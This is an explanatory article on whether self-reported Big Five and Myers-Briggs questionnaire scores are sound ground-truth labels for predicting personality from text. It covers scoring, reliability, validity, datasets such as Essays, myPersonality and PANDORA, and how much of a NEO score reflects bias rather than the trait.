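# Self-Report Questionnaire Scores as Ground Truth for Predicting Personality from Text

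## Personality questionnaires and the texts labelled with them

Psychologists mostly measure personality with self-report questionnaires. The respondent marks how well each of a series of short statements fits them and receives a score for each of several traits. Since about 2005, computer scientists have tried to predict those scores from things people write, such as student essays, blogs and Facebook posts. To learn to do this, a program needs example texts labelled with their writers' personalities. The labels usually come from questionnaires the writers filled in, and researchers treat the scores as ground truth, meaning the correct answers the program should give. Whether people's answers about themselves deserve that status is an open question, and it depends partly on which questionnaire each person took, how it was scored and what happened to the score afterwards.

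The traits are usually the Big Five: neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, low or irritable), extraversion (sociability and energy), openness (curiosity and a taste for art and ideas), agreeableness (kindness and trust) and conscientiousness (order and self-discipline). They are based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people will have a word for any difference between them that matters enough. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022) describes how several research groups independently collected English words for describing people and asked volunteers to rate how well each word fitted them. The groups then used factor analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together, and repeatedly found five sets. Later work in more languages suggests a sixth trait, honesty-humility, but 45 of the 60 text-based papers that Fang and colleagues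 reviewed used the Big Five.

A standard questionnaire for these traits is the NEO Personality Inventory, by the psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae. Its name comes from neuroticism, extraversion and openness. Text researchers generally cite the 1992 revision, the NEO PI-R, which has 240 statements. Eight statements measure each facet, a narrow trait such as anxiety or gregariousness, and six facets make up each domain, which is one of the Big Five. The full questionnaire therefore gives 30 facet scores and five domain scores, with each domain score based on 48 answers. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. People describe themselves on Form S, and someone who knows them describes them on Form R, which produces an informant report. A 60-item version, the NEO-FFI, gives only domain scores.

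The NEO is also a commercial product, so researchers who wanted to test thousands of people for free used other questionnaires.

### Scoring one facet by hand

The four statements below measure gregariousness, a facet of extraversion. They come from a free counterpart of the NEO, which Johnson (2014) shortened to four statements per facet in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*. The answers are invented and use a scale from 1 (does not fit at all) to 5 (fits very well).

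| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Love large parties | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | 5 | 5 |
| Prefer to be alone | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Avoid crowds | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

"Prefer to be alone" and "Avoid crowds" are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates lower gregariousness, so the scorer subtracts each of these answers from 6 before adding up the items. The total is 16 on a scale from 4 to 20.

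A score of 16 means little until it is compared with the scores of a norm group, a large set of people who took the same test. If the norm group averages 12 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4, this respondent is one standard deviation above average. The NEO reports results as T scores, on which 50 is average and each standard deviation is worth 10 points, so the respondent's T score is 60. That is about the 84th percentile if the group's scores follow a bell curve. Compared with a group of party-going students who average 16, the same respondent would be average.

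Reverse-keyed statements help correct for people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 5 to all four statements above gets 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, the middle of the range. But all four statements on Johnson's anxiety scale are keyed in the same direction ("Worry about things", "Fear for the worst"), so the same person would get the highest possible anxiety score. Johnson knew this and decided that it was more important for scales to be consistent than balanced.

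### From score to label

*Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) sets out a five-step procedure that still describes most work in the field. Researchers collect texts and a personality rating for each writer. They turn each text into features, such as the share of words that are "I" or that express negative emotion. They then fit a statistical model, which in the simplest case gives each feature a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the writers' ratings. Finally, they test the model on people whose data was not used to fit it.

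Newer programs use neural networks instead of hand-picked features, but they are still trained on self-report scores, which are their only evidence of what extraversion is. If the people in the collection who call themselves outgoing write a lot about parties, the program learns to predict extraversion from writing about parties.

Researchers can use the full score as the label and have the program predict a number. They can also divide the scores into classes, most often with a median split, which labels the top half of people on a trait "high" and the bottom half "low". The program then has only two classes to choose between, but two people who score a point apart get opposite labels if the median falls between them.

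### Correlation, reliability and validity

Almost every result in this literature is a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. Height and weight correlate positively because taller people tend to be heavier, but the correlation is well below 1 because there are many exceptions. A correlation of 0 means that a straight line relating the two sets of numbers doesn't help predict one from the other.

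Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the explained variance, the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other accounts for. If text scores for extraversion correlate .40 with questionnaire scores, they explain .40 × .40 = .16, or 16 percent, of the differences in those questionnaire scores, leaving 84 percent unexplained. Doing this calculation routinely is useful because correlations make relationships look stronger than they are.

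Reliability is the share of score variance that is repeatable. A statistic called alpha estimates it from how strongly people's answers to the statements in a scale correlate with one another. The four gregariousness statements above have an alpha of .79 in Johnson's sample of 21,588 internet users. Another way to estimate reliability is to test the same people again some weeks later. A reliable score can still be wrong, because someone who sincerely overrates their own tidiness will overrate it again next month.

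Validity is about whether a score measures what its name promises, and researchers check it from three directions:

- Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait. People who score high on one extraversion questionnaire should score high on another.
- Discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different traits stay distinct. If an extraversion score correlated .90 with a conscientiousness score, at least one of them would be measuring something other than its name.
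- Criterion validity is how well a score predicts what the trait should predict. A conscientiousness score ought to have some relation to students' grades, for example.

### What stands in for the NEO

The most common free alternative comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of personality statements that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented in 1996. Goldberg used it to build a 300-item imitation of the NEO, now called the IPIP-NEO. According to Johnson, Goldberg correlated answers to all 1,252 statements then in the pool with people's scores on the 30 NEO PI-R facets. For each facet, he kept the statements that correlated most strongly with it as candidates. He then removed near-duplicates, statements that did not fit the facet's theme, and statements that lowered the alpha.

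The IPIP-NEO scales closely follow the NEO PI-R scales they imitate, with an average correlation of .73, or .94 after correction for unreliability. The corrected figure estimates what the correlation would be if neither questionnaire contained random error. It is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The average alphas are .80 for the IPIP scales and .75 for the NEO scales, so the calculation is .73 / √(.80 × .75) = .94.

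The two inventories therefore measure nearly the same thing, which helps when comparing studies. But a text model is trained on observed scores, which include measurement error. With a correlation of .73, a NEO facet scale and its IPIP counterpart share only about 53 percent of their variance. Two people with identical IPIP scores for gregariousness could easily get different NEO scores.

Correlations are a little higher for broad domains. IPIP's *A Comparison between the 5 Broad Domains* lists correlations between a 60-item version, with 12 statements per domain, and the NEO PI-R domains. They range from .69 for conscientiousness to .84 for neuroticism, with a mean of .76. Johnson also reports one comparison, by Goldberg, in which the IPIP-NEO predicted health-related behaviour better than the NEO PI-R did, which supports its criterion validity.

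Oliver John and colleagues wrote the Big Five Inventory (BFI) as a separate questionnaire and did not choose its short phrases for agreement with the NEO. It covers the same five domains, but the IPIP figures do not apply to it.

### Essays

The classic collection is the Essays corpus, which the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King began. Psychology students wrote whatever came into their heads for 20 minutes. Mairesse and colleagues count 2,479 essays and 1.9 million words, or about 770 words per student. The labels come from the BFI, and no one in the corpus has a NEO score.

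In 2013 Celli, Pianesi and colleagues, in *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition*, released the corpus for a shared task, in which several teams try their programs on the same data. They write that the students took "the Big5 test", a phrase they had introduced with references to Costa and McCrae's NEO manual and a paper on the IPIP. They call the labels "gold standard" but note that these are self-assessments.

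The shared task also changed the labels. Mairesse and colleagues had used both continuous scores and classes, but Celli and colleagues released the essays with a high or low label for each trait, split at the median. Two papers that report results "on Essays" may therefore have tested different tasks, one predicting a continuous score and the other a high or low label.

### myPersonality

myPersonality was a Facebook app that David Stillwell, then about to start a PhD, launched in 2007 for a few dozen friends. It offered free psychological tests with instant feedback, and it spread. By the time it closed in 2012, about six million people had taken one of its personality questionnaires. Users could choose to donate their Facebook data as well. Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015), in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences*, put the share who did at about 30 percent, while Stillwell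 and Kosinski (2015), on the *myPersonality Project website*, put it at about 40.

*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) is the large study of language from this source. It covers 15.4 million status updates from just under 75,000 English-speaking users under 65 who had each written at least 1,000 words. The labels are continuous scores from an IPIP proxy for the NEO PI-R. Users could answer from 20 to 100 items, so some scores are based on four answers per trait and others on 20, but the dataset makes no distinction between them.

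Most researchers never had access to a dataset that large. Celli and colleagues released a sample of 250 users with about 9,900 status updates and labels from a 100-item IPIP questionnaire, given both as scores and as median-split classes. After Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the full data in April 2018, newcomers were left with small samples like this one.

Sources disagree about what the 100-item questionnaire was. Celli and colleagues describe the app as implementing the NEO PI-R's domains and facets, then say a few lines later that their labels come from the IPIP. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* likens the test to "the 100-item NEO-PI-R", although the NEO PI-R has 240 items. *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling* calls it an IPIP version of Goldberg's markers, a set of trait adjectives for the Big Five with no special tie to the NEO. Stillwell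 (2018), in *Predicting Psychology from Social Data*, lists a "100 question IPIP version of NEO-PI-R Traits", and he is probably the most reliable source because he built the app. On any of these accounts, the labels are not strictly NEO scores.

This vagueness is common. Of the 60 papers that Fang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used proprietary instruments whose quality outsiders cannot check, and five relied on scores or types that people had announced online, with no way to trace the test. Of the other 41, which used existing instruments, nine did not name the instrument and only four gave any information on its reliability or validity.

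### PANDORA

Reddit users are anonymous, write a great deal, and sometimes post their personality test results. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PANDORA, a dataset that uses these results as labels. It contains over 17 million comments by 10,288 users, but only 1,608 of the users have Big Five labels.

People reported their scores as raw numbers, percentages or percentiles, and some used words like "rock-bottom". The researchers extracted the numbers with search patterns, checked every one by hand, and corrected the roughly 20 percent that the patterns had got wrong. About 600 users' reports had no link showing which test they had taken, so the researchers used a classifier to predict the test from the wording. They sensibly discarded results from services that infer personality from text, since keeping them would have meant training one program on another's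 predictions.

The PANDORA labels come from several questionnaires. Of the roughly one thousand users whose test the researchers could identify from a link, 378 had used the commercial site Truity, 268 had taken a test called Understand Myself, and only 180 had taken the IPIP-NEO, in its 120- or 300-item form. Others had taken the BFI or a six-trait questionnaire.

Gjurković and colleagues converted all the scores to percentiles to put them on one scale, and did not divide them into classes. But a percentile ranks a person within a norm group, and different sites used different groups. Some used everyone who had taken the test online and others used a sample of students, often with an adjustment for age and sex. The same answers could therefore receive different labels on different sites. The users are also unusual, with the average user at the 62nd percentile for openness and the 37th for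 extraversion.

### Myers-Briggs types as labels

Far more people on the internet know their Myers-Briggs type than their Big Five scores. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) assigns one of two letters on each of four dimensions: introverted or extraverted, sensing or intuitive, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. The letters combine into 16 types, such as INTP. Most personality psychologists reject the test, largely because the evidence for its validity is weak, but the type labels are short, popular and easy for a program to find.

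In PANDORA, 9,084 users have an MBTI label, more than five times as many as have Big Five scores. The label comes from the user's flair, a short tag attached to their name on a forum. These labels began as an earlier Reddit collection, MBTI9k, which Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, puts at over 13,000 users. Another popular dataset, on the data-sharing site Kaggle, pairs posts from a personality forum with the types that about 8,700 members declared. In all of these, the label is the type the user claimed, and a flair doesn't show which test, if any, the user based it on.

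In PANDORA, 393 users have both MBTI and Big Five labels. The "introverted" label correlates −.75 with Big Five extraversion and at most .16 in absolute value with the other four traits, which is respectable convergent and discriminant validity. The correlations for the other MBTI labels are weaker, at −.58 between "perceiving" and conscientiousness, −.55 between "thinking" and agreeableness, and .43 between "intuitive" and openness.

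No MBTI letter measures neuroticism. The closest is "thinking", which correlates with it at −.34 and explains about 12 percent of the variance, so a program trained on MBTI types learns very little about how anxious or low a writer tends to be. Researchers also receive each dimension already split into two categories, with no underlying score to go back to. The labelled users are also heavily self-selected. Four of the 16 types (INTP, INTJ, INFP and INFJ) make up 75 percent of them, so a program that guessed "introverted and intuitive" for everybody would be right three times out of four.

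## What counts as the true answer about a personality

Whether self-reports make good labels depends on what the program is meant to predict, which researchers often don't specify. It could be at least four things: the trait itself, the writer's own view of it, the writer's reputation, or the personality that the text conveys to a reader.

A person's self-report, their friends' reports and strangers' impressions of their writing can differ widely. For example, an invented writer, Maya, fills in the NEO and gets a T score of 60 for extraversion, well above average. Two friends fill in informant reports, and both put her at 42, well below average. Strangers who read her blog, which covers gardening and old novels in long, careful sentences, think she is reserved.

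| Target | Right label for Maya's extraversion | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The trait | Unknown so far | Records of her behaviour in many settings |
| Her view of herself | High | Her own honest answers |
| Her reputation | Low, at least among these friends | Ratings by several people who know her |
| The personality the blog conveys | Low | Ratings by several people who have read only the blog |

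Maya's actual trait is harder to determine. Her friends may know her only from a quiet book club, while at work she runs a sales team and talks all day. In that case, the label of high extraversion may well be right. If she is just as quiet at work, she is probably mistaken about herself.

Psychologists also disagree about what a trait is. As Shchebetenko explains in *Personality Reported*, Costa and McCrae treat the five traits as biologically based tendencies that underlie behaviour. On this view, Maya could be an extravert whose circumstances have kept her quiet, and even a complete record of her behaviour might not reveal her extraversion. Whole Trait Theory instead describes a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states, so Maya's extraversion is roughly how outgoing she is from hour to hour.

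### Recognition and perception

*A Survey of Personality Computing* (Vinciarelli and Mohammadi, 2014) uses "automatic personality recognition" for inferring people's self-assessments and "automatic personality perception" for inferring the traits that observers attribute to them. If a program rates Maya's blog as reserved, the same output is wrong for recognition but correct for perception.

However, they define recognition in two ways. In the abstract, it means inferring someone's true personality. Later it means inferring self-assessments, which they describe as "traditionally considered" to be the true traits. The two definitions coincide only if people describe themselves correctly. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) has a similar problem, because it accepts both self-reports and observer ratings as a gold standard, and the two give opposite answers for Maya.

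Both surveys explain the tasks with the Brunswik lens model. Personality leaves traces in behaviour, called distal cues, such as the number of exclamation marks in a blog post. An observer perceives these in their own way, perhaps as an excitable tone, and judges the writer's personality from these perceptions, called proximal cues. Ecological validity is how strongly a distal cue correlates with the writer's trait, and representation validity is how strongly a proximal cue correlates with the observer's judgement.

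Suppose exclamation marks make readers think a writer is outgoing, but outgoing people use them no more than anyone else. A perception program, which predicts readers' impressions, should count exclamation marks, while a recognition program, which predicts the writer's actual personality, should ignore them.

Perception programs usually predict the average of several observers' ratings. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi point out that this average is not a personality anyone has attributed to the writer. If half of Maya's readers found her shy and half found her lively, the average would describe her as moderately sociable, although none of them saw her that way. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi still consider the average worth predicting because it captures what the ratings have in common.

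### The argument for questionnaire labels

Researchers who treat self-report scores as ground truth rarely spell out why agreement with them should measure accuracy, but the reasoning seems to be:

1. The writer has a stable trait.
2. The questionnaire score tracks that trait.
3. The errors in the score are unrelated to the text.
4. The text expresses the trait.

If all of this holds, a program whose text scores agree more closely with the questionnaire is measuring personality more accurately.

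Few psychologists would deny that people differ in lasting ways. Traits would not be stable if behaviour depended so heavily on the situation that no pattern carried over from one to the next. It is more plausible that people have lasting patterns that do not match the Big Five. Shchebetenko argues that the word studies behind the Big Five establish how people describe one another, which may differ from how their behaviours tend to occur together. To test this, researchers would record behaviour such as speaking turns and movements, without using trait words to select or group it, and check whether the same five dimensions appear.

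Maya's score may not match her behaviour, for ordinary reasons. If she grew up in a silent family, she may call herself talkative by comparison, and the questionnaire doesn't specify whom she should compare herself with. People also tend to see themselves favourably, and Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) note that the average person claims positive characteristics and denies negative ones. *What Personality Scales Measure* also describes biases from the respondent's "implicit personality theory", or assumptions about which characteristics go together. If Maya assumes that cheerful people are sociable, her cheerfulness may raise her extraversion score.

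The assumption that these errors are unrelated to the text is probably the easiest to violate, because the same person produced both the answers and the text. If Maya's blog were full of remarks about being a people person, a program could learn to give such remarks high scores. Its scores would then agree more closely with the questionnaire, but it would have learned her self-image, including any mistakes in it. Errors that are unrelated to the text, by contrast, make a program look less accurate than it is.

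Showing people their results could strengthen the link between the errors and the text. Users of myPersonality saw their results at once, and PANDORA's users posted theirs on the same site as their comments. Someone who has just been told that they are an extravert may start to write like one, or at least mention it. Shchebetenko proposes an experiment that could test part of this. Researchers would record a conversation, tell participants at random that their behaviour was typical of extraverts or of introverts, and see whether this changed how they described themselves.

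Some texts may also express very little about the trait. Calefato and Lanubile (2021), in *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research*, ran general-purpose tools on software developers' emails and compared the results with the developers' self-ratings. The tools agreed neither with the self-ratings nor with one another. The poor match with the self-ratings could be due to the labels, the emails or the tools, which were trained on non-technical writing. But bad labels can't explain why the tools disagreed with one another. If two tools meant to measure the same trait give a developer very different extraversion scores, at least one is wrong, whatever the developer's true score.

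A text can also reveal a lot about a person besides their traits. Some psychologists, for example, treat people's life stories as a separate layer of personality.

### Indicators without a direct reading

Psychologists lacked a true answer to check their tests against long before anyone built a text model. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the term "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate to explain how people behave and answer tests. No one can observe a construct directly, so every measure of it is only an indicator. If two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

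One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples applies closely to text models. A researcher wants to know whether people who count the dots in a certain test drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion for judging the test. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to think straightening a blotter is a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. Calling the ratings the criterion does not make them more accurate. Likewise, researchers who judge text scores against a questionnaire can't assume the questionnaire is more accurate unless they have separately shown that it measures the trait very well.

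Cronbach and Meehl recommend looking for a pattern across many measures. In their example, a hypothetical test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies in the example find correlations of .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost none with career aims or social class. Anxiety explains this pattern far better than ambition does.

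A construct's nomological network is the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observations. The network for extraversion might connect it to how many people someone talks to in a week and how their friends rate them.

The same reasoning can put rough limits on how much of a test reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16 percent of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, at least about .60² = 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent.

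Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative because the test and the problem might share something irrelevant. For example, Maya's text score and questionnaire score might both reflect her self-image, which is irrelevant to her trait.

A new measure can become more trusted than the one first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people could at first check only against their rough sense of hot and cold. They came to trust it over touch because different observers got the same reading, samples of a material melted at nearly the same temperature, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. Text scores could in principle become more trusted than questionnaires too, but they would have to relate more closely to other evidence about the trait, because agreement with the questionnaire could not show that they were better.

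#### The operationalist reply

Some of Cronbach and Meehl's contemporaries thought it was a mistake to look for a construct behind the test. On the operationalist view, the trait is what the test measures. Spiker and McCandless wanted to replace validation with statements of how well each test predicts other things. Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, although Cronbach and Meehl note that she supported something like construct validation elsewhere in the same article.

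Defining a trait as the score on a questionnaire would make text research much simpler. Maya would be an extravert because she scored 60, and a program that predicted 60 would be right. But each questionnaire would then define its own trait. Spiker and McCandless would apply the findings from an older test to a new one that predicts its scores. Cronbach and Meehl reply that this is safe only if almost no reliable variance in either test is independent of the other. The NEO facet scales and the IPIP scales that imitate them have a corrected correlation of .94, which still leaves about 12 percent of the reliable variance unshared (1 − .94²).

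A strict operationalist also couldn't say what a program predicts when its makers don't name the questionnaire. An employer who buys extraversion scores presumably cares much more about how people behave with customers than about how they fill in forms.

#### Who has authority over the answer

Another defence of self-report is that people know their own minds. W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*, a textbook chapter, suggests that psychologists who want to know what a person is like can simply ask them, and it lists lack of access to private experience as a weakness of informants. This is a good argument for using self-report to measure traits like neuroticism, since friends can only guess how much someone worries. The argument is weaker when the answer involves a comparison. Maya knows better than anyone whether she enjoyed last night's party, but to judge whether she is more outgoing than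 most people, she also needs to know how outgoing most people are.

Extraversion includes both private feelings and public behavior. Maya may love company but say little around other people. If she calls herself extraverted and her friends call her introverted, they are each right about part of the trait.

Hogan Assessments' *What is Personality?* takes nearly the opposite position. The company, which sells personality tests to employers, says reputation is the only aspect of personality that can be observed and therefore measured. That claim is too strong, because a researcher could count how often Maya speaks at a party without asking anyone's opinion of her.

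### The Trait-Reputation-Identity model

The psychologists Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly published a model in 2016 that keeps these viewpoints separate instead of choosing between them. Connelly explains in Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves* that they did so because if people believe they are more outgoing than their peers think, "that's important information to have about that person".

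The model needs ratings of the same person from that person and from at least two others. It then divides the ratings into components, which Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022) describe in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*. In simplified form:

- Maya's self-rating = trait + identity + random error
- Friend A's rating = trait + reputation + A's unique view + random error
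- Friend B's rating = trait + reputation + B's unique view + random error

The trait component is what all the raters share. Identity is specific to Maya's view of herself, and reputation is what her friends share with each other but not with her. The model assumes that the components are uncorrelated.

Suppose, using invented figures, that self-ratings correlate .40 with each friend's ratings across many people, and that two friends' ratings of the same person correlate .55. If every rater reflects the trait equally well, the trait accounts for 40 percent of the variance in each rating. Friends' ratings share a further 15 percent (.55 − .40), which is reputation. The remaining 60 percent of the variance in self-ratings comes from identity and random error. Researchers can separate those two by using several questionnaire statements, because identity affects a person's answers to all of them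 and random error does not.

With these figures, Maya's high self-rating and her friends' low ratings roughly cancel out, so the best estimate of her trait is close to average, a description that neither she nor her friends would agree with.

Under the model, a program trained on self-reports alone cannot separate trait from identity, because each training label combines trait, identity and random error in a single number. A program trained on the Essays corpus could therefore improve by predicting either one better.

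Several studies suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Wihler and colleagues summarise research by Connelly and others that related the components to job performance, helpful behaviour at work and students' grades. Reputation showed 13 of 20 possible relationships, and the trait component only four. However, job performance is often measured by somebody's opinion of it, which favours reputation. By contrast, in a study of people's motivation to engage in office politics, only the trait component was related to career success. In *What is the moral person like?* (2024), people donated more during a laboratory game if both they and others rated their moral character highly.

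The model's weak point is its assumption that what the reports share is true. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* notes that many models of perception define the overlap between self-reports and informant reports as accuracy. But as Shchebetenko points out, splitting up reports yields only parts of reports. If Maya constantly but wrongly told her friends that she was outgoing and they believed her, her mistake would become part of the trait component. And if she worried a great deal without showing it, her accurate report would count as identity, because nobody else reported it.

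### Measurement quality in text research

Researchers who predict personality from text have paid little attention to this. None of the 60 papers that Fang and colleagues reviewed dealt with measurement error, the difference between a measurement and the true value. Judging that error requires deciding what the score is supposed to measure. Maya's score of 60 may have almost no error as a measure of how she sees herself but a large error as a measure of how she behaves.

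Fang and colleagues distinguish random error, as when someone misreads a statement, from systematic error, as when a statement on the neuroticism scale measures something else. Random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. They expect programs that treat flawed scores as correct to repeat the flaws in their predictions. In support, they cite Nazar Akrami and colleagues, whose programs did better on small datasets with little measurement error than on large ones with a lot. The result is suggestive, but datasets that differ in label quality usually differ in other ways too.

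They recommend factor analysis of the answers to individual statements, which can help separate variation due to the trait from systematic and random error. But all 18 datasets they considered potentially shareable contain only total scores or types, so anyone who reuses them has to take the quality of the labels on trust.

Other checks don't require questionnaire answers. Researchers can make a trivial change to a text, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, and see whether the program's score changes. They can also check whether its scores for different traits correlate as they should. For example, conscientiousness and agreeableness should correlate more strongly than openness and neuroticism. Fang and colleagues knew of no text study that had checked such correlations.

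Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, can be high even when the predicted scores are at the wrong level. Eleven of the 60 papers had programs predict a continuous score, and nine of those used correlation to judge them. If a program gives everyone a T score exactly 10 points higher than their questionnaire score, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is wrong by one standard deviation.

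Fang and colleagues prefer R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences between people's scores and the average score. In this example both sums average 100 per person, so R² is 1 − 100/100 = 0, the same as for guessing the average for everybody. Two of the papers reported R², but their figures may be squared correlations, and by that method this program would get a perfect score.

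## How much of a NEO score reflects the trait

Robert McCrae, who co-wrote the NEO and earns royalties from it, estimates that the trait accounts for a little under half of the variance in a typical facet score from a single source, such as a self-report. Most of the rest is error that recurs every time the same person fills in the questionnaire.

McCrae divides a score into three parts. The true score reflects the trait. Method bias is one rater's consistent overestimate or underestimate of one person. Maya, for example, might think she is more anxious than she is. Random error is whatever changes from one sitting to the next.

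### What each statistic includes

Researchers can't see how much of one person's score is true score, bias or random error, but they can estimate the average size of each part by comparing scores across many people. When people take the same test twice within a few weeks, their true scores and biases stay the same and only the random error changes, so the retest correlation includes both true score and bias. When Maya and a friend both rate Maya, the true score is the same in both ratings but each rater has their own biases, so the correlation between raters, called cross-rater agreement, includes only the true score. Subtracting cross-rater agreement from the retest correlation gives the share of bias, and subtracting the retest correlation from 1 gives the share of random error.

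In this calculation, the correlation between self-reports and friends' reports is already the share of variance that reflects the true score, so it does not need to be squared. McCrae shows why in *Method Biases in Single-Source Personality Assessments* (2018). Suppose the true score accounts for 42 percent of the variance in each kind of report. Each then correlates with the true score at √.42, or about .65. If the two reports have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at .65 × .65 = .42.

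Internal consistency, or alpha, also includes bias, because Maya's exaggerated idea of her anxiety raises her answers to all eight anxiety statements together. But alpha misses some of the true score. The NEO's angry hostility facet has one statement about bitterness and resentment and another about being quick-tempered. Some people are resentful but not quick-tempered, which lowers alpha even though it is a real part of their personality. McCrae (2015), in *A More Nuanced View of Reliability*, calls these very narrow characteristics "nuances".

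There is good evidence that nuances are real. In *Cross-rater agreement on common and specific variance of personality scales and items*, Mõttus, McCrae and colleagues (2014) compared the self-reports of 2,658 Estonians with reports by people who knew them well. Even after they removed what each of the 240 statements shared with the rest of its facet, the two raters agreed to some extent on every statement, with an average correlation of .19. The raters would not have agreed if only error remained. In *The effects of specific and common variance on test–retest and self-other correlations*, Allik, Henry and de Vries (2026) found that the variance a facet's statements share is nearly double the variance specific to each, but that the specific variance had much more effect on retest correlations and self-other agreement.

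Typical values for the NEO are as follows.

| Statistic | What it includes | Domains | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (alpha) | Bias and part of the true score | .86 to .92 | .56 to .81, average .70 |
| Retest correlation | Bias and all of the true score | .88 to .91 | Median .82 |
| Cross-rater agreement | All of the true score | .48 to .66, average .56 | .39 to .63, average .49 |

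The alphas are American figures from *Psychometric properties of the Slovak translation of the NEO-PI-R questionnaire* (Lisà and Kohút, 2022), which lists them beside those of other countries. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Brain Arousal in the Resting State* gives the domain retest correlations, which are for the German version after one month. The agreement figures come from Mõttus and colleagues. The facet retest figure comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, cited in *Source method biases as Implicit Personality Theory* (McCrae, Mõttus and colleagues, 2018). That meta-analysis found a median facet agreement of only .44, so bias accounts for about 38 percent of the variance in a facet score (.82 − .44 = .38).

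For domains, *What Personality Scales Measure* uses an older study by Costa and McCrae, who collected self-reports and spouse ratings of neuroticism, extraversion and openness twice, six years apart. Each kind of report correlated about .80 with the same kind six years later, but self-reports and spouse ratings correlated only about .55 with each other. These correlations imply that 55 percent of the variance in domain scores is true score, 25 percent is bias and 20 percent is random error.

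However, some people may change over six years, which would lower the retest correlation and lead us to underestimate bias and overestimate random error. If the one-month retest correlation is about .90 and agreement is .56, bias is about 34 percent and random error 10 percent. With either retest interval, domain scores contain proportionally less bias than facet scores, because the biases specific to each facet partly cancel when the six facets are added.

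Other questionnaires show a similar gap between retest correlations and agreement between raters. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 people a test of six traits, including honesty-humility, twice, about 13 days apart. The median retest correlation was .88 for domains and .81 for facets. An earlier study of 2,863 pairs of raters had found median agreement of .54 and .43 on the same scales. The differences put bias at 34 percent for domains and 38 percent for facets. The non-NEO labels common in text research probably contain similar bias.

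A high alpha is poor evidence that a label is accurate. In Henry and colleagues' sample, raters did not agree more on facets with higher alphas (the correlation was −.07), but they did agree more on facets with higher retest correlations (.69). Alphas from the same students who supplied the agreement figures correlated .52 with agreement, but most of that relationship disappeared once Henry and colleagues took retest reliability into account.

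### Subtracting informant reports from self-reports

McCrae and colleagues found a way to look at the bias by itself. They used data on 3,214 volunteers in the Estonian Biobank, a large health study, including most of the data that Mõttus and colleagues had analysed. The volunteers had described themselves on the 240 statements of the NEO-PI-3, a slightly more readable version of the NEO PI-R, and someone close to each volunteer had described him or her on the same statements. Of these informants, 45 percent were spouses or partners, 29 percent other relatives and 15 percent friends. The researchers then repeated the analysis with 709 Czechs.

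They first converted every facet score to standard deviations above or below average, so that self-reports and informant reports were on the same scale. Then they subtracted:

- Maya's self-rating = true score + Maya's bias + random error
- Her friend's rating = true score + the friend's bias + random error
- The difference = Maya's bias − the friend's bias + leftover random error

Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the true score, which is the same in both. Maya's T score is 60 by her own rating and 42 by a friend's, or 1.0 standard deviation above average and 0.8 below. The difference of 1.8 standard deviations comes only from bias and random error, but it doesn't show whether Maya's rating or her friend's is further from the true score.

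We can distinguish bias from random error by looking at several facets at once. If Maya overrates her extraversion in general, her self-ratings will exceed her friend's ratings of her on warmth, gregariousness and activity alike. McCrae calls this domain-level bias. Random errors on different facets should be uncorrelated.

From American data, McCrae had predicted how the variance in a facet score would divide: 41 percent true score, 17 percent domain-level bias and 42 percent remaining error. Part of the remaining error is systematic too. Maya might have an exaggerated idea of her anxiety but not of her other neurotic traits, which is facet-level bias. *What Personality Scales Measure* gives a fuller split based on the same model, with a true-score figure one point higher:

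| Part of a facet score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| True score | 42% |
| Domain-level bias | 17% |
| Facet-level bias | 22% |
| Random error | 19% |

People with a T score of 60 for gregariousness are 10 points above the mean. If these shares are right and the parts are normally distributed, on average about 4 of those 10 points come from the trait, about 4 from bias and about 2 from random error. The mix could be very different for any one person.

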